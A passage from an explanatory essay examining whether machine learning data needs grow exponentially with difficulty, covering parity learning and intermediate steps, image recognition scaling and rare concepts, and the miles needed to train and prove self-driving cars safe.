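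Ordinary networks can learn parity when it depends on only a few of the input bits. Barak and colleagues trained 15 network designs on inputs of n = 10, 20 and 30 bits, of which k = 2, 3 or 4 counted. Every design had some learning rate at which at least a fifth of the trials succeeded within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew approximately as n raised to a power proportional to k, and the exponent increased for larger n. Accuracy usually stayed near 50% for most of the training and then rose abruptly, although the weights had been moving gradually towards the right bits all along. Making the network wider brought diminishing returns.

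These experiments used fresh examples at every step, so data and computation rose together. When Barak and colleagues reused a much smaller training set many times, networks could still learn the rule, first memorizing the examples and only later generalizing. Part of the exponential requirement is therefore for computation, not data. Estimates of the data requirement differ. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) estimates that standard gradient training needs on the order of n^k examples, while *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture of n^(k/2) and says larger models can often learn from fewer. With 10 relevant bits (k = 10), doubling the input length n multiplies the requirement by 1,024 under the first estimate and by 32 under the second.

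For a fixed k, both estimates are polynomial in n, and they become exponential only as k grows. Even then, parity doesn't support the super-exponential version of the argument, because the total number of candidates can never exceed 2^n, whatever k is. With 30 bits, going from three relevant bits to four multiplies the number of candidates by 6.75, but going from nine to ten multiplies it by only 2.1.

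### Circuits and programs

Russell, who compared a neural network to a tunable circuit, gives a more general argument for why complicated rules might need enormous numbers of examples. Signals pass through a circuit from input to output along fixed connections, whereas a program can repeat the same instructions as often as necessary. Russell argues that some rules that a short program can express therefore need vast circuits, and that a learner needs more examples to determine all the parts of a larger circuit.

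He illustrates this with the rules of Go. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. A program can check for a capture in a few lines of code, by starting from any stone in the group and following its neighbours. A plain circuit needs separate components for each of the 361 points on the board, and enough layers to follow the longest possible chain of stones. If a network has to learn each component separately, it doesn't learn to recognize a capture in the centre from a thousand examples of captures in one corner.

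The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the description, because singling out one rule among 2^b candidates takes about b answers. A description a thousand times longer may therefore require a thousand times as many examples. But a circuit is usually not exponentially larger than the program it implements. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) relies on a standard theorem that any program whose running time is polynomial in the length of its input has a circuit of polynomial size. The circuit can still be far longer than the program's text, because its size depends on how many steps the program runs. A page of code that runs for a million steps might need a circuit with millions of components. Learning it could take many more examples, but far fewer than if the circuit's size grew exponentially.

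A network with n hidden units can compute the parity of n bits, so circuit size also doesn't explain why training fails to find a solution. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, failed on parity in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025), which attributes the failure to a shortage of examples and not to a lack of size or depth.

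Many networks are also not plain circuits in Russell's sense. Some apply the same weights at every position of a board or image, so what they learn in one corner carries over to the rest. A language model that writes out its reasoning feeds each output back in as new input and can repeat an operation many times, as a program does. Russell's argument is therefore strongest against a network that must answer in a single pass.

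### How intermediate steps change the growth rate

Parity becomes much easier if the training examples include partial results. Suppose that bits 3, 8, 17 and 26 out of 30 count. From final answers alone, a learner has to distinguish between 27,405 possible groups of four. With partial results, each example contains three labels:

1. the parity of bits 3 and 8;
2. the parity of bits 17 and 26;
3. the parity of the first two results, which is the final answer.

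If the four bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the labels are 1, 0 and 1. For each of the first two steps, the learner has to find the right pair among 435. The third step has 496 possible pairs, because there are now 32 quantities to choose from, the 30 bits and the two partial results. The three steps have 1,366 possibilities in total. With 32 relevant bits out of 64, the same method leaves fewer than 136,000 possible pairs, compared with about 1.8 × 10^18 possible groups of 32 bits.

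Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that gradient training can find these pairs. Their one-layer transformer starts by giving equal weight to all earlier bits and results. For each partial result, the gradient has a term for each pair that measures how consistently the pair's parity matches that result. The right pair matches in every example, so its term grows in proportion to the number of examples, while a wrong pair matches about half the time, so its term grows only as the square root of that number. If the number of examples grows slightly faster than d², where d is the number of bits, the right pairs' terms become large enough compared with the others for the transformer to learn the rule in a single update.

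Kim and Suzuki also trained small transformers on 100,000 examples of 64 bits each. With 32 relevant bits, the model trained only on final answers did no better than chance. Adding partial results to the training target was not enough if the model had to build each step on its own earlier mistakes. It succeeded when the training program supplied the correct earlier steps, or when a filter blocked later steps until the earlier ones were reliable. Their proof about training without partial results is weaker than these experiments suggest. It establishes an exponential minimum number of updates only when the training set is exponentially large. For smaller sets, the minimum it establishes is polynomial.

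Wies and colleagues had already proved a similar result for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. They also trained a transformer the size of the language model BERT to compute the parity of half the bits in inputs of 8 to 256 bits. Without intermediate results, it had learned nothing about 32-bit parity after more than two million training steps, but with them it learned the task easily. They extended the theorem to every function that a program can compute in polynomial time, provided the examples include enough intermediate results. This directly addresses the circuit argument, because a network can learn each small part of a circuit separately when the intermediate results are labeled.

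Longer chains require more accurate steps. Wies and colleagues show that the error in the final answer is at most the sum of the errors in the steps. If each step is wrong 1% of the time, a four-bit parity, which takes three steps, is wrong at most 3% of the time. A parity with 32 relevant bits takes 31 steps, so the limit rises to 31%.

More recent work has reduced how much a model must write out or be shown:

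- *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) and *Learning through Internalization* (2026) prove that a transformer can learn parity from written steps and then learn to answer without writing them.
- In the experiments of *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), models that wrote steps were perfect on inputs of 8 to 256 bits and fell to chance when the experimenters erased the steps. Models that wrote none still learned parity in 15 of 18 runs if training supplied a running target at every position. With only the final answer as a target, they reached 66% on 8 bits and 50% on longer inputs.
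- *Learn Your Own Thoughts* replaces written steps with a sequence of lessons, in which the model learns the parity of the first k bits before moving on to k + 1.

### Who supplies the steps

All these methods depend on information that the final answers alone do not provide in a usable form. To write down the parity of bits 3 and 8, a supplier must already know that these two bits matter. Arranging lessons from easy to hard requires the same kind of knowledge. The learner avoids the exponential search because the supplier has already done it or never needed to.

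Labeling the intermediate steps takes almost no effort for parity, because a short program can label millions of them. In other tasks, it can bring back the knowledge acquisition bottleneck of expert systems, because experts again have to explain their reasoning, though for individual cases rather than as general rules.

People have written many such explanations for other reasons, in textbooks and worked solutions. Tsilivis and colleagues studied how common they need to be, using 50-bit parity. In their training data, a quarter of the examples contained all the steps and the rest gave only the answer. After a transformer was trained to predict some ten million of these examples, its most likely answers were still no better than guesses, because it imitated the short examples. When it produced a long answer, however, it wrote correct steps, and a brief period of further training on its own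 attempts, with rewards for correct ones, raised its accuracy to 100%. In a simplified model, they proved that this works as long as worked examples do not become exponentially rarer as the input gets longer. If they did, the amount of text needed to include a few worked examples would itself grow exponentially.

The steps must also be consistent. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) traces learning from intermediate steps to Rivest and Sloan in 1988. It proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a problem can remain intractable when correct solutions from just two sources with different methods are mixed, even if solutions from either source alone would make it easy. The proof covers the worst case for rules built from repeated weighted votes, not for parity. In such cases, a small, well-filtered set of solutions can be more useful than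 a very large mixed one.

These findings weaken the second premise of the argument for an AI winter, that purely data-driven methods have only examples to learn from. A model that trains on textbooks may still have only examples, but those examples contain much of the structure people have already worked out. The number of examples a task needs depends on what each example contains as well as on how difficult the task is.

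### How far real tasks resemble parity

Parity is hard partly because its inputs are perfectly random. Suppose that four bits out of 30 count, as before, but each bit is 1 only 10% of the time. The total is odd in about 30% of cases. When a given relevant bit is 1, the total is odd about 76% of the time, while an irrelevant bit doesn't change the rate. A learner can therefore find the relevant bits by checking all 30 one at a time, without comparing all 27,405 groups of four. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks learn parity efficiently when the inputs have helpful patterns of this kind.

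Some useful tasks resemble parity. Weijters and colleagues also studied date calculation (finding the weekday of a given date). Knowing only the day of the month reveals almost nothing about the answer, yet their network learned this task too without expert guidance. Encryption is an extreme case, because its designers remove every partial hint. Arithmetic and long chains of logic are milder cases, since one wrong step can spoil the result. Wies and colleagues cite an experiment on adding eight-digit numbers in which written intermediate calculations raised accuracy from around 35% to over 99%.

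Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built a task that combines parity with perception. A network received k small images, each containing a sloping line, and had to say whether the number of lines with a particular slope was odd or even. When the network was trained on the final answer alone, learning became much slower as k increased, until it made no progress in the 20,000 steps allowed. With separate labels for the individual slopes, it learned within 2,500 steps. Although the network could easily recognize a line, it struggled to learn to do so from an answer that depended on all the lines at once.

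Nobody knows how often ordinary tasks contain such a combination. Barak and colleagues leave open how much language processing and programming involve hidden searches like parity, and Wies and colleagues say that researchers do not yet know which tasks require decomposition. Parity is probably a reasonable model for exact calculations in which many facts interact and nobody has recorded the intermediate results, but it is a poor model for recognizing objects in photographs. A snout, a patch of fur and a lead each make "dog" a more likely answer, and small features combine into larger ones, so a network can improve gradually without anyone labelling the intermediate steps.

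## Image recognition, from common objects to rare ones

Photographs contain many partial hints but also a huge number of variables. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in image recognition, consists of 150,528 numbers. No collection of photographs could be large enough to teach a network an arbitrary rule about so many numbers. Networks nevertheless learned to recognize common objects in the 2010s, and researchers have since measured how much worse they do on rare ones.

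### The curse of dimensionality

Suppose a learner has to predict a quantity from one variable and needs an example in each tenth of its range. Ten examples are enough. With two variables it needs one in each of 100 squares, with three, one in each of 1,000 cubes, and with d variables, 10^d examples. Statisticians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

The problem is less severe if the quantity changes gradually, because each example then gives some information about nearby points. Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, restate a limit that Stone proved in 1982. For the hardest functions of a given smoothness, the best possible method has an error of roughly

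error = c × n^(−2s/(2s + d))

Here the error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the true value, n is the number of examples, and d is the number of variables. The smoothness s is roughly how many times one can differentiate the function, and c is a constant.

If the function is twice differentiable (s = 2) and has 10 variables, the exponent is 4/14, so halving the error takes about 11 times as much data. With 1,000 variables, the exponent is 4/1,004, and halving the error takes 2^251 times as much data, or about 3.6 × 10^75. The function would have to be differentiable 200 times to reduce that factor to about 11.

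For a fixed number of variables, this is an ordinary power law. But with each additional variable, the data needed to halve the error grows by a constant factor, about 1.19 when s = 2. If difficulty means the number of variables, data needs grow exponentially with difficulty, as the argument for an AI winter requires. A better algorithm can't avoid this growth, because Stone's rate is the best possible. According to *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2025), the only way to avoid it is to make further assumptions about the structure of the function. Since image recognition works, the relationship between photographs and their labels must have structure of this kind.

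### How few variables describe a photograph

Real photographs vary in far fewer ways than images with random pixel values, which almost always look like static. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of variables needed to describe it. As a vase turns in front of a camera, thousands of pixels change at once, but the angle alone is enough to describe each picture, so the intrinsic dimension of the series is one.

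Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of image datasets from the distances between neighbouring images. Doubling the radius around a point roughly doubles the number of neighbours within it on a line, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by 2^d in d dimensions. Their estimates for the ImageNet photographs ranged from 26 to 43 dimensions, depending on how many neighbours they used. To check the method, they produced pictures of basenji dogs with an image generator, varying only ten of its inputs, and got estimates close to ten.

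They then trained networks to distinguish basenjis from beagles in generated pictures. Pictures with a higher intrinsic dimension took more examples to learn, but enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side had almost no effect. Real photographs mostly followed the same pattern, so intrinsic dimension is probably an important influence on data needs, but not the only one.

Kohler and colleagues proved that gradient descent can come very close to Stone's rate with the intrinsic dimension in place of the number of variables. This requires far less data than 150,528 dimensions would, but still a lot. With s = 2, halving the squared error takes about 180 times as much data at 26 dimensions and about 3,400 times as much at 43.

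The dimension that matters for a particular task may be lower still, because a classifier can ignore details that don't affect the label, such as where a dog stands in the picture. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, therefore measured dimension inside trained networks, in the last layer before the output. They reasoned that a network in effect cuts the space of images into cells and fits a flat piece in each. Halving the width of the cells in d dimensions takes 2^d times as many parameters (adjustable connection strengths). It also divides the squared error by 16, because the gap between a smooth curve and a flat piece shrinks with the square of the cell's width. The squared error should therefore fall roughly as N^(−4/d), where N is the number of parameters.

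Earlier measurements of image classifiers had given an exponent of about 0.5, meaning that quadrupling the number of parameters halves the error. Under the formula, that exponent corresponds to eight dimensions. The formula fitted small image classifiers and artificial tasks fairly well, but gave only a loose bound for language models. It also relates error to the size of the network rather than the number of examples, so it is only indirect evidence about data requirements.

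### Parts within parts

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) doubt that low dimension is the main explanation. They cite an estimate of about 50 dimensions for ImageNet. Learning a generic function of 50 variables would take more than 10^20 images, but ImageNet has about 10 million. Simpler methods that compare whole images can also exploit low dimension and smoothness, yet deep networks do much better on many benchmarks.

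Some researchers think the important property of pictures is that they have parts within parts. A portrait contains a face, the face contains eyes, and the eyes consist of edges. To study this, they invented an artificial task called the Random Hierarchy Model. A program replaces a class label with one of m equivalent groups of high-level features. It then replaces each of those features with one of m equivalent groups of lower-level features, and continues for L levels. A network receives only the bottom row of symbols and has to name the class. The equivalent groups work like synonyms, since exchanging one for another never changes the class.

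Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks learn the task from about C × m^L examples, where C is the number of classes. A network with one hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs. The table applies their formula to a task with 8 classes, 8 alternatives at every level and features in groups of two.

| Levels | Symbols in each input | Possible inputs | Examples for a deep network |
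|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.9 × 10^28 | 262,144 |

Doubling the length of the input multiplies the number of examples required by 8, so the requirement grows as the cube of the length. This growth is polynomial in the length, though exponential in the number of levels. Even polynomial growth can be impractical, since an input of about a million symbols would require 9 × 10^18 examples with these settings. If photographs do follow such a hierarchy, it must have fewer levels or fewer alternatives.

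Deep networks succeed at this task because some groups of low-level symbols occur more often in one class than in another. Once the training set is large enough to distinguish these differences from chance, a network can learn which groups are interchangeable, treat them as a single feature and do the same one level up. The Random Hierarchy Model has such differences, unlike parity, because Cagnetta and colleagues drew its rules at random, and random rules leave some correlation between the parts and the label. But even deep networks suffered from the curse of dimensionality when the training method left their internal features almost unchanged.

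Mathematicians have not fully explained why ordinary training finds such hierarchies. Kohler and colleagues note that the proofs for layered functions assume the best possible network. They add that nobody knows whether gradient descent can find an equally good one without an exponentially large network or exponentially many training steps.

### Measurements from 2012 to 2017

The practical breakthrough came in 2012, when a deep network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, whose training set contained 1.2 million photographs. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), according to *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020). Faster hardware mattered as much as the data, since by then GPUs could run neural networks more than 35 times as fast as ordinary processors.

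Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) reported in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that error falls as a power law of training set size. They found this pattern in image recognition, speech recognition, translation and language modelling, although theory could not yet explain the exponents.

*Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) tested training on Google's internal collection of 300 million images, 250 times as many as ImageNet. Networks were trained first on this collection and then to find and label objects in a standard test, COCO. They scored 3.3 points higher (out of 100) than a network that had started from ImageNet, or 4.4 points higher if they had started from both collections. These gains work out to between 1.4 and 1.8 points per tenfold increase in images.

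The larger collection also had worse labels, so the comparison involves quality as well as quantity. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that about 20% of the labels were wrong and that the images were unevenly distributed. There were 2 million images of flowers, but more than 3,000 of the 18,291 categories had fewer than 100 images each, and more than 2,000 had fewer than 20. Such a distribution has a long tail of categories that are each rare but together make up a large share of what a system may encounter. Collecting another 300 million images in the same way would add roughly 2 million more images of flowers and fewer than 20 of each of the rarest categories.

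### The forecast of an unaffordable ImageNet

Thompson and colleagues gave the most explicit warning that image recognition would stall. Their argument concerns computation, but it starts from data:

1. In general, the typical size of an error can fall no faster than 1/√n, so halving it takes at least 4 times as many examples.
2. Deep networks work best with more parameters than examples, so the network must also become 4 times as large.
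3. The cost of training is proportional to the number of examples multiplied by the number of parameters, so it rises 16-fold.

Computation therefore grows at least as the fourth power of performance, if performance means 1/error. In a comparison of published ImageNet models, the exponent was closer to nine, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 13.9. With an exponent of nine, halving the error takes 512 times as much computation. If computation grows as the square of the data, it also takes about 23 times as many images.

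At the time, the best error rate was 11.5%, and training such a model cost about $1 million. They projected that reaching 5% would take 100,000 times as much computation and cost about $100 billion, and that reaching 1% would cost 10^20 dollars. They also fitted an exponential formula, which matched the results from almost a decade of models about equally well but put the cost of reaching 5% at 10^19 dollars, 100 million times as much as the first projection.

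Even the cheaper forecast depends on how one measures computation. A 100,000-fold increase corresponds to roughly the fourteenth power, which Thompson and colleagues estimated from the hardware and training time that papers reported. They estimated the ninth power from the number of operations in a single pass through the network. At the ninth power, cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% would take about 1,800 times as much computation, or roughly $2 billion at the same prices.

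Later results fit both estimates. Google's CoCa model reached 91.0% accuracy on ImageNet in 2022, an error rate of 9%. The ninth power implies that this improvement took about 9 times as much computation, and the fourteenth about 31 times. Both increases are plausible, since the computation behind leading systems had grown about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2019. But such a small improvement is a weak test of a forecast for 5% error, and 1% error may never have been a sensible target. Sharma and Kaplan point out that a power law must level off if the data contains noise, and some ImageNet photographs have wrong or ambiguous labels, which more training cannot fix.

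Thompson and colleagues presented their projections as a reason to change methods. They estimated that three years of improvement in algorithms had been equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, better algorithms alone would provide the equivalent of a 1,800-fold increase in about ten years and a 100,000-fold increase in fifteen.

They also ran a simulation to show how much data prior knowledge can replace. Only ten of its 1,000 variables affected the answer. A model restricted to those ten did as well with 15 observations as a model using all 1,000 did with 1,500. A standard technique that favours solutions with few variables cut the number of observations needed from 1,500 to 175. A model with nine of the right variables and one wrong one started well but soon stopped improving. Built-in knowledge saves the most data when examples are scarce, but it can limit a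 system later if it is incomplete, as XCON's rules were.

### Counting how often a concept appears

ImageNet has roughly the same number of images in every category, unlike the web. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied how well models recognize things that are rare in their training data. Their title is the closest image research has come to claiming that data needs are exponential.

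The study covered 34 models. Ten were versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with the name of every category and picks the best match. Researchers call this "zero-shot" recognition because the model has not trained on labelled examples for that test. The other 24 models, including several versions of Stable Diffusion, generate images from descriptions. The models had trained on five public collections, which ranged in size from 3 million to 400 million pairs of images and captions.

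Udandarao and colleagues took 4,029 concepts from 27 evaluation datasets: 17 for classification, two for matching images to text and eight for image generation. The concepts included objects such as "tench" (a fish), scenes such as "abbey" and actions such as "brushing teeth". To count how often each concept occurred in a training collection, they looked up its words in an index of all the captions and ran an automatic tagging program over all the images. They counted an image-caption pair only if the concept appeared in both. The caption and image had no concept in common in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the collection.

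They then grouped the concepts by frequency and averaged the accuracy within each group. The table gives their results for one CLIP design (ViT-B-16) trained on four different collections.

| Training collection | Pairs | Accuracy at 0 matches | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 3 million | 4% | 12% | 17% | 27% | 39% |
| CC-12M | 12 million | 16% | 26% | 32% | 46% | 57% |
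| YFCC-15M | 15 million | 21% | 25% | 30% | 39% | 46% |
| LAION-400M | 400 million | 52% | 52% | 57% | 61% | 71% |

From 1–10 matches upwards, each tenfold increase in frequency adds about 9 percentage points on average for CC-3M and about 6 for LAION-400M. Udandarao and colleagues found this log-linear trend across network designs, phrasings of the category names and performance measures. The trend also appeared in image generators. In a small study, six people judged whether Stable Diffusion's portraits of 360 public figures looked like their subjects, and the likeness improved in the same way as a person's name appeared more often in the captions.

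Two further experiments tested other explanations for the trend. A model might recognize common concepts well only because its training data contains near-copies of the test images. Udandarao and colleagues therefore examined a model whose training set of 200 million images had been stripped of the 50 million most similar to ImageNet's test images. Its accuracy fell substantially, but the trend remained. A concept that is common on the web might also be easier to recognize for reasons other than its frequency. They also examined a model trained on 30 million artificial images and captions, in which different concepts were common and rare, and found the same trend, which is good evidence that frequency itself matters.

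### Exponential in accuracy, not in difficulty

The title's claim is correct if progress is measured in percentage points of accuracy, because a log-linear trend means that equal gains in accuracy require exponentially more data. But the trend describes how one model gets better at recognizing a concept, not how much more data a harder concept would need, and Udandarao and colleagues did not rank their concepts by difficulty.

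Their table also contains evidence against the idea that each concept requires a fixed number of examples. The model trained on LAION-400M was 52% accurate on concepts with one to ten matches, while a model of the same design trained on CC-3M was 39% accurate on concepts with thousands of matches. The LAION-400M model did equally well on concepts with no matches. This is partly because the strict counting method misses examples, so the model may have seen concepts that were counted as having none. But it had also seen far more examples of other concepts. The figures therefore support the reply to Russell that earlier concepts make later ones easier to learn, and they suggest that the effect is large.

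Accuracy also varies a good deal between concepts in the same group, so frequency predicts accuracy on a single concept less well than the smooth trend in the averages suggests. Above about 10,000 matches, accuracy sometimes fell. Udandarao and colleagues attribute this to words with several meanings, such as "watch" and "bear", and to broad words such as "dog", which cover very different pictures. They did not add examples of a single concept while keeping everything else the same, which would have been the most direct test of how much one more example helps.

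### Let It Wag!

More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent from the web datasets used for training, and largely the same concepts were rare in each dataset. Udandarao and colleagues built a benchmark called Let It Wag! from 290 of the rarest, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They tested 40 CLIP models on its 130,000 photographs.

Every model scored lower than it did on ImageNet, by between about 12 and 37 percentage points. Rarity probably accounts for only some of the drop. Many of the 290 categories are species of bird or variants of aircraft, and an Airbus A300B4 is hard to tell from an A310 no matter how many pictures of each a model has seen.

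The gap was also narrower for the strongest models. Among models trained on the same 2 billion pairs, the largest had 17 times as many parameters as the smallest. The smallest recognized 42% of the rare concepts and scored 67% on ImageNet, while the largest recognized 64% and scored 80%. The larger model improved more on rare concepts than on common ones, without any new data. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and if the pattern has continued, the gap is smaller today.

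Combinations of concepts could be a more serious problem than rare concepts. The 4,029 concepts form about 8 million pairs and 11 billion groups of three. If a model needed separate examples of every combination, the data required would grow exponentially with the number of concepts in a picture. Udandarao and colleagues studied each concept only in isolation and left this question open. The Random Hierarchy Model gives some reason for optimism, since deep networks trained on a few thousand of its combinations learned to classify millions of others. But its rules never produce ambiguous groups, whereas the relation between a rider and a horse in a photograph can take many forms.

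### Choosing which images to use

A log-linear trend or a power law describes what happens when researchers add more data of the same kind, but choosing examples carefully can bring faster gains. Suppose a learner has to find the point on a line from 0 to 1 where the right answer changes from no to yes. A thousand random examples leave a gap of about 1/500 around that point. If the learner picks each new example in the middle of the remaining gap, nine examples achieve the same result. Each further example halves the gap, so it shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

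*Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) applies this idea to image datasets. If a program could accurately rank training examples by how much they contribute, discarding the least useful ones could in theory make error fall exponentially with the size of the remaining dataset. In experiments on ImageNet and two collections of small images, error fell faster than a power law. The paper also compares ten ranking methods on ImageNet and introduces one that takes little compute, needs no labels and performs about as well as the best methods that use labels.

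However, the improvement may not extend to very small selections. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score each example and keep the highest-scoring ones are generally unsuitable when they keep 30% or less of the data. The largest savings should appear in that range. Selection also reduces only the cost of training, and perhaps of labelling, because somebody still has to gather the large collection of images it starts from.

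Even so, ordinary web collections contain many images that could be left out. Removing copies and near-copies from LAION-400M cut it to about 200 million images. The choice of images can matter more for rare concepts than for common ones. The largest CLIP models trained on DataComp and CommonPool, two collections from the same research project, differed by only 3 points on ImageNet but by 16 on Let It Wag!, which tests rare concepts. The smallest models, however, differed by more on ImageNet (46 points) than on Let It Wag! (39).

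A simpler remedy for a rare object with a name is to search for pictures of it. If a collection of 400 million pairs contains 100 pictures of a wormsnake, reaching 10,000 by enlarging the whole collection takes 40 billion pairs, while a search for "wormsnake" has to find only 9,900 more photographs. To build Let It Wag!, Udandarao and colleagues searched Flickr, Bing and DuckDuckGo and collected about 450 verified photographs per concept, although half of those concepts had fewer than 100 matches in LAION-400M. Such a search works only if people know what is missing and somebody has already photographed it, and many rare events on the road meet neither condition.

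## Driving and robotics, where data must be gathered in the physical world

Developers of self-driving cars have to find new mistakes in their software by driving until one happens, either in traffic or in a simulation realistic enough to provoke it. They can't find these mistakes on the web, because the software hasn't made them yet. As the software improves, mistakes become rarer and take longer to find.

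### What an extra nine costs

If a car fails on one mile in 10,000, its engineers need about a million miles of driving to collect 100 failures to train on. If the car improves from four nines (99.99% of miles without a failure) to five, it fails on one mile in 100,000, and collecting 100 failures takes ten million miles. Each further nine multiplies the driving by ten, so the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of nines but only in proportion to the distance between failures.

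This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that 100 new examples are always enough to eliminate nine out of ten failures. If errors fell only as the square root of the data, cutting them tenfold would take 100 times as much data, as in the earlier power-law example.

In his interview with the Carnegie Council, Russell estimated how reliable a self-driving car needs to be. A taxi driver who works eight hours a day for ten years drives for about 100 million seconds. A serious mistake is possible in any of those seconds, yet a good professional should get through them all without a serious accident. That is a reliability of eight nines (99.999999%) per second. A car with six nines fails once in a million seconds, or about every 35 days on the taxi driver's schedule. Russell thought people would accept self-driving cars only at about nine nines, ten times the reliability of a professional.

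Russell doubted that training examples alone could produce a self-driving car. Human drivers cope with unfamiliar situations because they know what they want to achieve and avoid, and what the car will do when they press a pedal. A network trained only to copy drivers has not been given this knowledge, so it has little basis for deciding what to do in situations its examples didn't cover. Russell recommended the approach of chess programs, which constantly reach new positions and choose a move by working out where each option leads.

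### How many miles prove that a car is safe

A self-driving car may become safe long before anyone can prove that it is. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles a car would have to drive to prove its safety through test driving alone.

Let p be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a developer needs a record so good that a car with rate p would have less than a 5% chance of achieving it. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

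n = 3/p

Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how far self-driving cars must travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than human drivers'. The distance is three divided by the human death rate per mile. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

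The table applies the rule to Russell's nines, assuming the same average speed.

| Reliability per second | Average distance between failures | Failure-free miles needed as proof |
|---|---|---|
| Six nines | 6,900 miles | 21,000 |
| Seven nines | 69,000 miles | 210,000 |
| Eight nines | 690,000 miles | 2.1 million |
| Nine nines | 6.9 million miles | 21 million |

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they are enough only if there are no deaths. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the requirement rises to 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a fatality rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths in crashes involving the cars. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far. Injury rates take far fewer miles to study because injuries are more common. At the human rate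 of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires only about 4 million miles.

On a mailing list for safety engineers, the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini defended the calculation but pointed out that it assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same, and that distance driven is the only evidence (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Strictly, the count would start again with every important software update. Developers can avoid some of this by adding other evidence, such as simulated crashes and tests of individual parts.

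None of these figures measures how much data a network needs to learn to drive. A developer could train a car on one million miles of driving and still need hundreds of millions to prove that it kills fewer people than human drivers do.

### Missed forecasts and closures

Three forecasts from Tesla and Ford about self-driving cars proved wrong. In 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, expected cars to drive themselves completely within about two years. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021. In 2019 Musk predicted that a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

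Companies then began to give up. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020 and Lyft sold its own in 2021. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed with billions of dollars, closed in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles were still a long way off.

That same month, Chawla and colleagues warned that the failure of heavily promoted projects such as self-driving cars could trigger another AI winter. They thought deep learning worked well in complex but static situations, and that changing ones such as traffic might need a new scientific approach.

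Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), lasted two years longer. In October 2023 a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market.

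The accident resulted from a rare combination of events, the kind a test fleet might never encounter. Years earlier, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that public anger over a crash by an immature system could stop the whole industry.

### Waymo's record

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). By September 2026 it had about 4,000 vehicles and was selling more than 500,000 rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

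Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

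If they averaged 25 miles an hour, Waymo's cars had one injury crash per 215 million seconds of driving and one serious-injury crash per 13 billion. Both counts include crashes that other drivers caused. By Russell's measure, that is a reliability of more than eight nines for injuries and about ten for serious injuries. In 2020 Russell said that no company was close to the reliability he thought necessary, and that even Waymo was approaching it only by day, in good weather and on well-marked roads.

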